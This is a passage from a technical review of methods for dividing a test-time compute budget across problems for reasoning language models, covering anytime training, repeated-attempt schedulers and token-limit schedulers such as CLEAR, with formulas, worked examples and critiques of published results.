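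Forcing the models to answer at different limits gives more relevant evidence. Qu and colleagues compared the models' accuracy up to each limit with a hypothetical solver's, which is always right after one episode. MRT had the smallest shortfall, even when a program extended the reasoning to twice the training limit of 16,384 tokens. In a separate test, a simple length penalty did much worse than MRT, lowering a stronger model's average accuracy from 54.5% to 50.8%.

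AnytimeReasoner's best result on the 2024 AIME was 32.7%, compared with 30.3% for MRT. This difference doesn't show which training objective is better, because Qi and colleagues trained AnytimeReasoner on about ten times as many problems.

### Measuring how early good answers appear

Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, proposed a single score for how quickly answers improve. They cut reasoning at a series of checkpoints, such as every 100 tokens up to 800, and had the model answer from each partial text. Their Anytime Index is

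the area under the curve of the best average score so far / (range of token limits × highest score reached by any method).

Suppose the average scores at 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens are 20%, 60%, 50% and 70%, and the highest score of any method is 80%. The best scores up to each point are then 20%, 60%, 60% and 70%. The area under these best scores is 200 × (40 + 60 + 65) = 33,000, and dividing it by 600 × 80 gives an index of 0.69.

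The index uses the best score so far, so it hides any decline. On AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 43.9% across the checkpoints but only 32.0% at the largest budget, and its index was still 0.54. A scheduler needs to account for such a drop, because it means that more tokens reduce accuracy. The index is also relative to the best method in the comparison, so values from different studies aren't directly comparable.

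To improve the index, Zhang and colleagues used preference data that the model generates itself. The model writes 64 reasoning runs per task. At each checkpoint, a program ranks the partial texts by the quality of the answers they lead to and pairs a good one with a poor one of the same length. The pairs that differ most in quality go into the prompt as examples for new tasks. The model's weights don't change, but Zhang and colleagues suggest training on the pairs as future work.

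Averaged over three kinds of task, the index rose by 0.01 to 0.11 for all seven models tested. On trip planning, every model improved, one of them by 0.32. On AIME, the index rose by more than 0.01 for only two models and fell for two others. An AIME answer is either right or wrong, but trip planning awards partial credit for each requirement that an itinerary meets, so an unfinished plan still earns some credit.

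The examples also use tokens. For trip planning, eight pairs of partial texts, from 100 to 800 tokens long, add about 7,200 input tokens to guide at most 800 tokens of reasoning. Input tokens usually cost less than output tokens, but if the budget counts both, including the examples could do more harm than good.

### Changing the limits during training

Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, object that AnytimeReasoner uses the same distribution of stopping points throughout training. As the model improves, it should need fewer tokens for easy problems, while hard ones may still benefit from long reasoning. They propose a curriculum that sorts problems into four difficulty groups and updates each group's average token limit after every pass through the training problems:

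average limit = initial average × (1 − 0.6 × pass rate) + 0.3 × (1 − pass rate) × 4,096.

If the average token limit starts at 1,500, it falls to about 810 for a group of problems that the model solves 90% of the time and rises to about 2,520 for a group that it solves 10% of the time. The number of problems drawn from each group is proportional to pass rate × (1 − pass rate), so the model practices most on problems that it solves about half the time.

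Rahman and colleagues' other main criticism is that using separate policies for thinking and summarising prevents the quality of the answer from improving the reasoning. They replace the two policies with one that receives the token limit as an input. Their criticism somewhat misdescribes AnytimeReasoner, because Qi and colleagues normally use a single model for both skills and reward its reasoning based on whether the answers are correct. Rahman and colleagues also state that BRPO compares only runs cut at the same limit, but its baseline uses scores from earlier cuts.

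The complete method scored 52.7% on MATH with a limit of 512 tokens, compared with 48.6% for AnytimeReasoner and 44.2% for GRPO. At 4,096 tokens, the scores were 71.8%, 70.1% and 68.7%. The largest gain over AnytimeReasoner, 8.3 points, came from solving two more problems in a set of 24 from the AIME. Adding the curriculum to otherwise identical versions raised accuracy on MATH by only 0.6 to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The single policy added 1.6 points, but it receives the limit in advance, so the model is no longer being trained for an unknown stopping point.

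### What steadier curves offer a scheduler

Anytime training could make a shared budget easier to divide, even if it slightly lowered the accuracy of long runs. In the earlier example with 12,000 tokens, problem C had only a 5% chance after 4,000 tokens and 95% after 8,000. Suppose training made the curves for B and C steadier but lowered their peaks:

| Tokens spent on the problem | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
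|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| B, after training | 0% | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| C, after training | 0% | 30% | 55% | 85% |

With 8,000 tokens for each problem, the model would now solve 2.57 problems on average instead of 2.72. But with 12,000 tokens to share, it would solve 2.05 instead of 1.95 under the best division, which is now an equal split. The greedy rule finds this split too. If the scheduler had to stop C after 4,000 tokens, the model would have a 55% chance of solving it instead of 5%.

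Steady curves also make marginal gains easier to estimate. If the chance of success has been rising by 10 points per thousand tokens, it is reasonable to expect a similar or slightly smaller gain from the next thousand. On a problem with a threshold, the lack of progress so far doesn't help predict the next gain. In use, a scheduler can't see whether an answer is correct, so it would have to rely on past response curves or on signs such as agreement between trial answers. Four trial answers of 128 tokens would use up to 512 tokens at each check.

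The published curves are averages, so they don't show that the answer to each problem improves steadily. Suppose ten problems have thresholds at 800, 1,600 and so on up to 8,000 tokens, and the model has no usable answer to a problem before its threshold. The average curve would still rise steadily. Anytime training could raise that average by lowering the thresholds, even if every problem still had one. A scheduler would benefit from the shorter solutions, but stopping before a threshold would still leave that problem without a usable answer.

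Training will not remove every threshold, because some problems have no short solution and give no credit for partial work. Tasks with partial credit, such as trip planning, suit anytime reasoning much better.

### Stopping points set by other problems

In anytime training, the designer chooses how likely each stopping point is. Under a shared budget, the stopping point for one problem depends on how much the tokens would help on the others. With the original curves for A, B and C, the best division stops at 2,000 tokens on A and B and at 8,000 on C. Training with equal weights at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens would put half the weight on stops that this division doesn't use. A different budget or set of problems would need different stops, so it is reasonable to train on a wide range of them, but this doesn't teach the model when to leave a problem. Zhao and colleagues instead train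 a model on several problems that share one limit.

Nobody appears to have published a test of anytime-trained models under a shared budget. Qi, Qu, Zhang, Rahman and their colleagues all evaluated one problem at a time. Fan and colleagues tested seven models in their exams, and Wang and colleagues tested eight in their contests. All were ordinary releases, and none was described as anytime-trained.

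A direct test would be fairly simple. Fan and colleagues used the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in their exams, and Qi and colleagues also trained one version of it with AnytimeReasoner and another with GRPO. Giving all three versions the same exams would show whether anytime training makes the model better at dividing a budget itself. Running them under the same outside scheduler would show whether that training makes their reasoning easier to stop and resume.

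## Schedulers that hand out repeated attempts

A scheduler can let each attempt run to its end and decide only how many times the model tries each problem. It then allocates the budget in complete attempts, and the model normally writes each one without seeing the earlier ones. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

### The gain from one more attempt

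Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves the problem. The first k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Another attempt adds something only if they all failed and the new one succeeds, so

gain from attempt k + 1 = p(1 − p)ᵏ.

When attempts succeed independently with probability p, each attempt adds (1 − p) times as much to the chance of solving the problem as the one before. Returns always diminish, so the greedy rule finds the best division. A token threshold can still exist, but it lies within a single attempt, and the scheduler allocates only whole attempts.

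Suppose a scheduler knows that three problems have success chances of 50%, 10% and 1%. The best division changes as the budget grows:

| Total attempts | 50% problem | 10% problem | 1% problem | Solved on average | Solved with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1.51 | 1.32 |
| 30 | 6 | 22 | 2 | 1.91 | 1.75 |
| 99 | 7 | 28 | 64 | 2.41 | 2.25 |

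With three attempts to assign, the scheduler gives them all to the easiest problem, because a third attempt there adds 0.125 and a first attempt at the next problem adds only 0.10. The hardest problem gets no attempts until the 29th, but by the 99th it has received almost two thirds of the budget.

Nguyen (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* that if every problem has already had k attempts, the next attempt gains most on problems where the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt and 10% after nine. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) derives nearly the same result, that the gain peaks where a problem's hardness equals the number of attempts so far. Its measure of hardness roughly equals the average number of attempts needed to solve the problem.

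### Without a perfect checker

The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. In practice this requires a checker that recognises a right answer, such as a set of tests for a program.

Under majority voting, extra attempts can lower accuracy. If a problem has only two possible answers, three votes raise accuracy from 60% to 64.8% when p is 60%, but lower it from 40% to 35.2% when p is 40%. With more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. But a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which was worth 64 attempts with a checker, will rarely be worth any under voting. Returns also don't diminish smoothly. If a coin toss settles ties between two answers, a second vote doesn't change accuracy, but a third does.

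*PETS* (2026) assigns attempts greedily, giving each one to the question where it most raises the chance that voting picks the answer that unlimited voting would, though that answer can be wrong. In Nguyen's comparison, with Qwen2.5-7B and an average of four attempts per question, PETS scored 56.7% and an equal split scored 59.8%.

Nguyen's own method starts with two attempts at every question. It gives no more attempts to questions where the two agree, and splits the rest of the budget evenly among the others. At low budgets, this raised accuracy over an equal split by an average of 2.3 percentage points across five models. Nguyen derives the method from the gain formula, and the optimisation reduces to this simple rule because two attempts can only agree or disagree. A question therefore gets no more attempts if the model makes the same mistake twice.

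An imperfect reward model, which scores answers without access to the correct one, limits the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach. Suppose the reward model accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one in 5% of all attempts, and the scheduler keeps the first accepted answer. However large the budget, that answer is correct only two times in three when each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, and one time in six when the chance is 1%.

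In *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 32 attempts at each MATH500 problem. It got at least one right answer on 68.80% of the problems, but the reward model selected a right answer on only 49.45%.

### Predicting the gain from the question

The chance p is unknown when a question arrives, and measuring it by sampling could take more attempts than the scheduler would ever give the question. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) predicts p instead. Most later schedulers of this kind build on this paper.

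For mathematics, they had a model attempt each training problem 128 times and recorded the share of successes. They then trained a predictor to estimate this share from the question alone. The predictor can be a small network that reads the model's internal state after it processes the question, which adds almost no computation. The formula converts each estimate into the gain from each further attempt, and the greedy rule uses these gains to allocate attempts. For chat, where answers are scored rather than marked pass or fail, the predictor estimates the gains directly.

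The greedy step needs the whole batch of questions at once. For questions that arrive one at a time, Damani and colleagues built an offline version. It sorts a held-out set of questions into bins by predicted difficulty and works out the best number of attempts for each bin. A new question gets the number for its bin. Total use matches the budget only on average, and only if new questions resemble the held-out ones.

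In tests of Mathstral-7B on mathematics problems, a perfect checker picked the answers. When the budget averaged eight or more attempts per problem, both versions matched the performance of an equal split with 25% to 50% fewer attempts. The gains were marginal when the average was below eight.

Damani and colleagues saved at most 10% on ordinary chat requests, and even perfect knowledge of the gains would have saved only 15% to 25%. When they kept only the requests whose answers varied most or least in score, the saving rose to between 25% and 40%. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for neural networks that plan routes. An equal split was close to optimal on the kind of problem the networks had trained on, and the benefit of moving attempts between problems was predicted by the spread of difficulty within a workload rather than by its average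 difficulty.

### Errors about small chances

With large budgets, prediction errors made the batch version of Damani and colleagues' scheduler do worse than an equal split on programming problems. Half of these problems had a measured success rate of zero, compared with 5% of the mathematics problems. If the predictor gives such a problem a 1% chance of success, the scheduler favors it once the easier problems have had their attempts.

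A scheduler that overestimates its chances on impossible problems can do worse than an equal split. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on ten problems and no chance on ten others, but the scheduler believes the impossible ones have a 1% chance. With 600 attempts, it gives 26 to each solvable problem and 34 to each impossible one, and solves 9.35 problems on average. An equal split solves 9.58, and a scheduler that knew the true chances would solve 9.98.

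The offline version stayed ahead of the equal split on programming. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the bins, which group impossible problems with those that are only unlikely to be solved, so a small error in one problem's estimate no longer gives it a large budget.

Damani and colleagues' first grading program rejected some right answers because of their notation, such as 25/2 where the answer key had 12.5. Easy problems then appeared unsolvable, so the scheduler gave them very few attempts.

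Solving a hard problem by sampling more uses many tokens. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail 37% of the time, and it takes 299 attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success.

Yang and colleagues tested estimates of a model's success rate over many runs that take less compute to obtain. They use the term capability calibration for how closely such an estimate matches the actual rate. One estimate came from a probe, a linear predictor that uses the model's internal activations and takes less compute than generating one token. Another was the model's own stated chance of answering correctly. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, dividing the budget using either estimate worked better than splitting it equally, and using the measured success rates worked best.

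Stated confidence was far less reliable for some other models. Yang and colleagues measured reliability with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the measured success rate, so lower is better. On AIME problems, stated confidence scored 0.058 for GPT-OSS-20B but 0.409 for Qwen3-8B, which is worse than the 0.280 expected from random numbers. A probe on Qwen3-8B scored 0.058.

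Probes can also fail. On GPQA, the probe for Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.157 (lower is better). The published figures imply that predicting the model's average accuracy for every question would have scored 0.128 or lower, and a scheduler using that prediction would split the budget equally. The Brier score also barely changes with the error that hurt the programming results, since predicting 1% when the true rate is 0% adds only 0.0001.

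### Stopping when a problem is solved

Zuo and Zhu avoid prediction altogether. They treat the division as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler learns which machines pay while playing them. Their basic algorithm works by elimination:

1. Every problem starts on an active list.
2. The model makes one attempt at each active problem, and a checker or reward model scores it.
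3. A problem whose score reaches a set threshold leaves the list.
4. The rounds continue until the budget runs out or the list is empty.

They prove a guarantee for the case where every problem is solvable and the checker is perfect. If each attempt solves a problem with probability p, the probability that n attempts all fail is at most e^(−pn). With N problems, giving each one (1/p) × ln(N/δ) attempts therefore limits its risk of failure to δ/N, and the risk that any of them fails to δ. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the total number of attempts needed is the sum of 1/p over all the problems. An equal split has to give every problem as many attempts as the hardest one needs. For three problems with success probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1%, the totals without the logarithmic factor are 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 attempts for the uneven split and 3 × 100 = 300 for the equal split.

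This guarantee applies to solving every problem, which a tight budget rules out. With only 12 attempts for those three problems, elimination solves about 1.44 on average, compared with 1.32 for the equal split. It falls short of the best fixed division, which solves 1.51, because it tries the 1% problem as often as the 10% one while both remain unsolved. A scheduler that was given each problem's chance of success and also stopped trying a problem once it was solved would solve about 1.68.

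The measured gains depend heavily on the checker. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH500 and an average of 16 attempts, an equal split produced at least one right answer on 59.60% of the problems. Zuo and Zhu's method raised this by 10.70 points when it used the correct answers as the checker. With a reward model as the checker, elimination raised it by 3.85 points, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose by only 2.45 points. The smaller figures are the better guide to real use, where the correct answers aren't available.

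The algorithm can also work with voting, removing a problem when, for example, more than half of its answers agree. This raised accuracy by 3.33 points, or one problem in 30, with Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME and an average of eight attempts. An equal split needed four times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy.

Elimination never drops an unsolved problem, so problems the model can't solve keep receiving attempts until the end. Zuo and Zhu collected 56 MATH500 problems that the small Llama model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. It still hadn't solved 43 of them after 500 attempts, and plain elimination did poorly on this set.

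A variant did better by favouring problems with more varied answers, measured by entropy, and adding a bonus for problems with few attempts. It also capped the attempts at each problem. Entropy helped because the model produced malformed answers more often on unsolvable problems, which lowered their entropy. But the difference was small, with an average entropy of 4.53 for solvable problems and 4.33 for the others.

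### Two rounds instead of many

Elimination is slow because each round has to finish before the next can begin. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) uses only two rounds, and all the attempts within a round can run at the same time. In one example from the paper, two prompts share 50 attempts, with success chances of 95% and 5% per attempt. Splitting the attempts equally solves 1.72 prompts on average. Making ten attempts at each prompt and then giving the other 30 to whichever remains unsolved raises this to 1.87.

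The drawback is that the first round doesn't adjust for difficulty, so it wastes attempts on easy problems. Zuo and Zhu prove that if every problem gets m attempts at the start, the total number needed to solve them all grows with the sum, over all problems, of the larger of m and 1/p.

AdaBoN scores each answer with a reward model and tries to maximise the sum of the prompts' best scores. In the main tests, five prompts shared 600 attempts. AdaBoN first gave each prompt 90 attempts and used the results to estimate its distribution of scores. It then simulated how much further attempts would raise each prompt's best score, and handed out the remaining 150 greedily. Raman and colleagues prove that the expected best score has diminishing returns, so the greedy rule would be optimal if the estimated distributions were exact.

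Raman and colleagues compared AdaBoN with an equal split on everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model, the median win rate was between 54% and 62%, where 50% means no advantage. A win rate doesn't show the size of the improvement. They also report that AdaBoN competes with equal splits that have 20% more budget. They calculate this figure by adding up AdaBoN's chances of at least matching equal splits of every size up to 240 attempts per prompt. An equal split with 120 attempts per prompt would also score above 120 on this measure, so the real saving is probably smaller.

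The weakest results came from pairing a Qwen model with the ArmoRM reward model, which gave a median win rate of 49% on a set of safety-related prompts. Most of the score distributions had a long tail of low scores, so a few attempts usually came close to the best score and more attempts could add little. A simpler rule, which divided the last quarter of the budget in proportion to the spread of each prompt's scores, did no better than an equal split.

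### Following disagreement

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *DynScaling*, use neither a checker nor a reward model. Their scheduler starts with eight samples per question and then repeatedly gives eight more to the questions with the highest priority:

priority = share of answers that differ from the most common one + c × √(ln(total samples so far) / samples on this question).

The second term favours questions with few samples. With c at its usual value of 1/4 and 800 samples taken in total, a question with 50% disagreement after eight samples has a priority of 0.50 + 0.23 = 0.73. A question with 56% disagreement after 32 samples has a priority of 0.56 + 0.11 = 0.67, so the scheduler samples it later.

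With Gemini 1.5 Flash on GPQA, the full method scored about three points above the best alternative at most budgets, and accuracy dropped when Wang and colleagues removed the priority scores. At small budgets, up to 80% of the extra samples went to questions the model was getting wrong. That share fell as the budget grew but stayed above 50%. Extra samples don't necessarily correct a wrong answer, though. When a model guesses on a question beyond its ability, it gives varying answers and the question keeps receiving samples, while a question with a consistent wrong answer receives few.

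Only four of the eight samples in each group are independent attempts. For the other four, the model reads reasoning from the first four and continues from there. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against output tokens, which leaves out the compute used for this reading.

In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) gave each copy of a model working on a single question a fixed window for both reading and writing, so every message from another copy left less room to reason. Independent attempts with a majority vote did at least as well as debate between the copies in 93% of 980 settings, and their advantage was largest when the window was small. The study's average regret of 1.40 percentage points is relative to the best number of copies, so it doesn't measure the loss from dividing a budget among several questions.

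### Attempts of unequal length

All these schedulers can count attempts as if they cost the same, but a hard problem often takes more tokens per attempt than an easy one. Zuo and Zhu tested the effect by stopping elimination when it had used as many tokens as the equal split. The table gives the share of MATH500 problems with at least one right answer, again for the small Llama model with a reward model:

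| Average attempts per problem | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 41.80% | 50.75% | 59.60% | 68.80% |
| Elimination, same number of attempts | 43.70% | 53.75% | 63.45% | 71.45% |
| Elimination, same number of tokens | 42.70% | 52.10% | 60.90% | 69.95% |

Elimination's gain over an equal split shrinks by between half and two thirds when both methods get equal tokens instead of equal attempts, probably because elimination moves attempts towards problems with longer solutions. The gain didn't shrink on LiveCodeBench questions about what a piece of code will output, tested with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and an average of eight attempts. Elimination scored 91.02% there with equal attempts and 91.65% with equal tokens, compared with 81.05% for the equal split. The checker in those tests compared answers with the correct outputs.

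A scheduler can account for length by dividing the expected gain from the next attempt by the tokens it is likely to use. An attempt with a 10% chance of success and an expected length of 8,000 tokens yields 0.0125 expected successes per thousand tokens. One with a 5% chance and an expected length of 2,000 tokens yields 0.025, so the scheduler should try it first despite its lower chance of success. The scheduler must forecast length as well as the chance of success, and a stuck attempt can run far beyond the forecast. In Zuo and Zhu's AIME tests, a single attempt could use up to 38,912 tokens.

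## Schedulers that set how long each problem may run

A scheduler can also give each problem a single attempt and decide how many tokens that attempt may use. This requires a rough estimate of each problem's response curve before the model starts. The curve may have a threshold, so the scheduler can no longer safely assume diminishing returns.

### Predicting the response curve

Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured response curves on GSM8K with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They generated 100 runs for each question, interrupted each run every 16 tokens up to 256, and made the model answer at each stop. A question's curve is the share of correct answers at each of the 16 stops.

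They then trained small neural networks to predict the 16 values before the model began reasoning, using its hidden state, the internal numbers it computes while reading the question. The best predictor used layer 16 of the model's 28, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.742 with the measured values. A fine-tuned copy of the model that predicted the values from the question's text reached only 0.444.

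The scheduler starts every question with 16 tokens and repeatedly gives the next 16 to the question with the largest predicted gain. With the layer-16 predictor, this method beat an equal split when the budget averaged up to about 96 tokens per question, but fell behind somewhere between 96 and 128. Brown and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors. The greedy rule makes such errors worse because it picks the largest predicted gains, many of which are overestimates. It also stops when no further gain is predicted, even if tokens remain, whereas an equal split uses them all.

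In a cruder method, Brown and colleagues sorted questions into three classes by the model's success rate at 256 tokens, counting roughly the top fifth as easy and the bottom fifth as hard. A classifier predicts each question's class from its text, and all questions in a class get the same limit. The scheduler chooses the three limits by trying all 4,096 combinations on the classes' average curves. This method beat the finer predictions at every budget they compared, probably because class averages smooth out errors about single questions, as Damani and colleagues' bins did.

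The classifier was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for labelling every question medium. OpenAI's o4-mini, given one example of each class, was right 41.6% of the time. Simple questions can be unexpectedly hard for a small model on a short budget. One of the "hard" examples asks how many metres James runs a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week.

The largest gain over an equal split was 7.9 percentage points with the same number of tokens, more than half the gain of an oracle that applied the greedy rule to the measured curves. These results come from one small model, one easy test and very tight token limits. In Nie and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 744 tokens on GSM8K, about three times the largest limit used here.

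### Learning to copy the best division

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, train a classifier to predict each question's budget level. They first measure accuracy at every level on a set of training questions. They then label each question with the level that has the highest score, defined as accuracy minus a penalty for compute. The penalty rate is set so that total compute roughly matches the budget. A set of decision trees learns to predict the labels from 16 features, such as the question's length, whether it contains fractions, and an uncertainty estimate from one model call that uses little compute. Zhai and colleagues prove that wrong predictions lower the average score by at most the share of questions mislabeled times the largest loss that one wrong label can cause.

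The experiments vary the number of sampled answers per question, taking a majority vote over 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them, though the method could also set reasoning lengths. On 200 MATH questions with a budget averaging three answers per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4% with the method and 49.1% with an equal split. This 12.8% relative gain is the largest in the study.

The equal split was a weak baseline. It could use only the listed levels, so it took two answers per question and left a third of the budget unspent. Voting over two answers is also no more accurate on average than taking a single answer, which scored 49.5%. Assigning levels at random scored 51.5% with an average of 2.98 answers per question. The learned scheduler scored 3.9 points higher than random assignment and used only 2.58 answers per question.

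In all the main tests, the learned scheduler came within 0.4 to 1.4 points of the oracle, which used the labels, and it matched at least 91% of those labels. But these scores varied by only about 0.1 points between random splits of the data, far less than expected from 40 held-out questions, so they probably include questions from the training set. In a separate test on held-out data, the classifier matched 82% of the labels, compared with 75% for always predicting the same label. A ranking of the features also includes the model's measured accuracy on the question, which a scheduler wouldn't have for a new question.

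The labels show that few questions are worth extra tokens. Even with a budget of three answers per question, the oracle gave a single answer to between 63% and 69% of the MATH questions, depending on the model. Most of the remaining budget went to questions of medium difficulty.

### CLEAR's curve and formula

Wan and colleagues set token limits directly, with a scheduler called CLEAR (Constrained Latent-utility Equilibrium Allocation for Reasoning). It assumes that the utility of spending t tokens on a query is zero up to a threshold τ, then surges, and eventually declines:

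utility = α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)) for t ≥ τ.

The parameter α is the slope of the utility curve just after the threshold. Utility peaks 1/β tokens after the threshold and then declines. It is a score, not a probability, and can be far greater than 1.

If each token costs λ, the best limit maximises utility minus λt. Let x = t − τ be the tokens beyond the threshold. At the best point, the slope of the curve equals the price:

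αe^(−βx)(1 − βx) = λ.

Writing u for 1 − βx turns this into ueᵘ = λe/α. The Lambert W function solves equations of this kind, because W(z) is the number w for which weʷ = z. The best limit is therefore

t = τ + (1/β)[1 − W(λe/α)].

CLEAR then checks whether the query is worth attempting. The per-token penalty λ applies to every token, including those before the threshold, so CLEAR abandons a query when its utility at the best limit is no more than λt. This rule most affects queries with high thresholds.

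Wan and colleagues allow α and β to differ between queries in the theory, but consider β too hard to predict for a new query. In practice all queries share the same α and β, and this simplifies the formula a great deal. The bracket is then the same for every query, so each admitted query gets its own threshold plus the same extra allowance. Substituting the best limit into the abandonment test shows that CLEAR admits a query only if

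τ < (1 − u)²/(βu).

The right-hand side is also the same for every query. CLEAR therefore admits all queries below some threshold length and abandons the rest.

Suppose three queries have thresholds of 300, 600 and 700 tokens, each query's utility peaks 200 tokens after its threshold, and the price is 9% of α. Then u is 0.2, the extra allowance is 160 tokens and the cutoff is 640 tokens. The first two queries get 460 and 760 tokens, and the third gets none because its threshold is above the cutoff.

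### Searching for the price

CLEAR finds the price by bisection. It starts with the range from zero to α and halves it 40 times, choosing which half to keep by checking whether demand at the midpoint exceeds the budget. This takes almost no time compared with generating text.

Wan and colleagues state that exactly one price makes demand equal the budget, because each query's limit falls steadily as the price rises. But the limit falls steadily only while the query stays admitted. In the example, lowering the price slightly admits the third query, and total demand jumps from about 1,225 tokens to 2,087, so no price makes demand equal the 1,500-token budget. CLEAR would keep the division that fits and leave about 275 tokens unused, unless an optional last step distributes them.

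Zhai and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They claim that a single penalty per token always gives an exact solution, but the earlier three-problem example with 12,000 tokens contradicts this. Their own search missed some budgets because total token use changes in steps as the penalty varies, so they randomly mixed the labels from two neighbouring penalties to meet the target on average.

### What sets the extra allowance

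CLEAR uses the predicted length of a whole solution as a proxy for the threshold. The predictor is DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model with 86 million parameters. Wan and colleagues trained it to predict the logarithm of the token count of the main model's solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems.

The value of α has almost no effect. The formula depends only on λ/α, so if α doubles, the search settles on twice the price and the same limits. Wan and colleagues confirmed this by varying α. They set β from the budget:

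β = 1 / max(ε, average budget per query − average predicted length),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This choice leaves the price with little to do.

When the average budget exceeds the average predicted length, 1/β equals the surplus per query. At a price of zero, CLEAR abandons no queries and gives each one its predicted length plus that surplus. This uses the exact budget unless a query's limit reaches the model's maximum.

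When the average budget is below the average predicted length, 1/β shrinks to ε, and the extra allowance nearly vanishes. CLEAR then admits the shortest queries first, giving each its predicted length, until the budget runs out. The curve's surge and decline hardly affect the result in either case. Replacing the curve with a triangle or a parabola changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points at 256 tokens per query, and the parabola stayed within 0.2 points of the original throughout.

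With an allowance of almost nothing, the cap may also cut off a solution that runs just 20 tokens past its predicted length.

### Results on four streams

Wan and colleagues tested CLEAR with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four streams of 500 queries from six mathematics tests. The streams mix easy and hard questions in different proportions, and the U-shaped one has many at both extremes. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent of an equal split, CLEAR and the oracle, in that order:

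| Average tokens per query | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.0 / 14.6 / 19.0 | 12.4 / 16.4 / 21.6 | 17.4 / 18.8 / 23.6 | 21.6 / 22.8 / 26.0 |
| Mostly easy | 9.0 / 33.0 / 42.2 | 33.8 / 40.4 / 48.4 | 45.6 / 47.6 / 49.8 | 49.0 / 49.0 / 49.8 |
| Mostly hard | 1.0 / 6.2 / 9.6 | 5.0 / 6.8 / 11.4 | 6.8 / 8.2 / 12.8 | 11.4 / 12.8 / 16.6 |
| U-shaped | 4.4 / 18.6 / 26.4 | 18.4 / 23.2 / 27.6 | 25.4 / 26.8 / 30.2 | 27.2 / 27.6 / 32.8 |

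The oracle has the true solution lengths and takes the shortest solvable queries first. On the balanced stream, the equal split's regret relative to the oracle is 84% at 256 tokens and 17% at 2,048, compared with 23% and 12% for CLEAR.

CLEAR's gain comes mostly from skipping queries with long predicted lengths, as results from simpler schedulers show. On the balanced stream at 256 tokens, dividing the budget in proportion to predicted length scored only 0.6%, worse than an equal split, because the long queries get the most tokens and still don't get enough. Dropping the half of the queries with the longest predictions raised the score to 11.0%. An "auction" that admits queries in order of predicted length, shortest first, scored 14.2%. CLEAR scored 14.6%, which is two more correct answers in 500 than the auction.

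This is roughly what we would expect if CLEAR reduces to shortest-first when tokens are scarce. CLEAR drops half the queries only when the average budget is below 80% of the average predicted length. At 512 tokens per query, CLEAR scored differently from the proportional rule on all four streams, so the dropping rule must have been active and predictions must have averaged more than 640 tokens. Budgets of 256 and 512 tokens per query were therefore both scarce by CLEAR's definition. At 2,048 tokens, CLEAR, the auction and the proportional rule scored the same as one another on every stream.

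Other methods scored higher than CLEAR in four cells. At 512 tokens, dropping the longer half did better on the balanced stream (17.0% versus 16.4%) and the mostly hard stream (7.2% versus 6.8%). TALE-EP, a version of TALE that scales a larger model's length estimates to fit the shared budget, did better on the mostly hard stream at 1,024 tokens (9.2% versus 8.2%) and the U-shaped stream at 2,048 (29.0% versus 27.6%). TALE-EP also puts the limit in the prompt, whereas CLEAR only cuts the model off.

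In a separate test of the balanced stream at 256 tokens, the equal split scores 5.4% and CLEAR scores 19.4%, instead of 3.0% and 14.6%. Wan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The gap between the two methods is large in both tests, but a lead of two answers over the auction is well within the variation between tests.

With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, CLEAR's lead over an equal split was at most 2.4 points. On the balanced stream at 1,024 tokens, the equal split scored 16.4%, CLEAR 18.8% and the oracle 28.8%, so CLEAR's regret was still 35%. At 4,096 tokens, the plain proportional rule beat CLEAR on all four streams, by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

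Wan and colleagues tested CLEAR on programming problems using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with four attempts per problem. It raised accuracy over an equal split from 36.8% to 43.1% on HumanEval+, from 39.4% to 45.9% on MBPP+ and from 16.2% to 19.8% on BigCodeBench. They had retrained the length predictor on solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reuse problems from those sets with stricter checks. The predictor may therefore have been trained on the lengths of some test solutions, so the 3.6-point gain on BigCodeBench is more reliable. They didn't run the auction on code, so these results don't show whether using a price improves on shortest-first.

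### Predicted length and the chance of success

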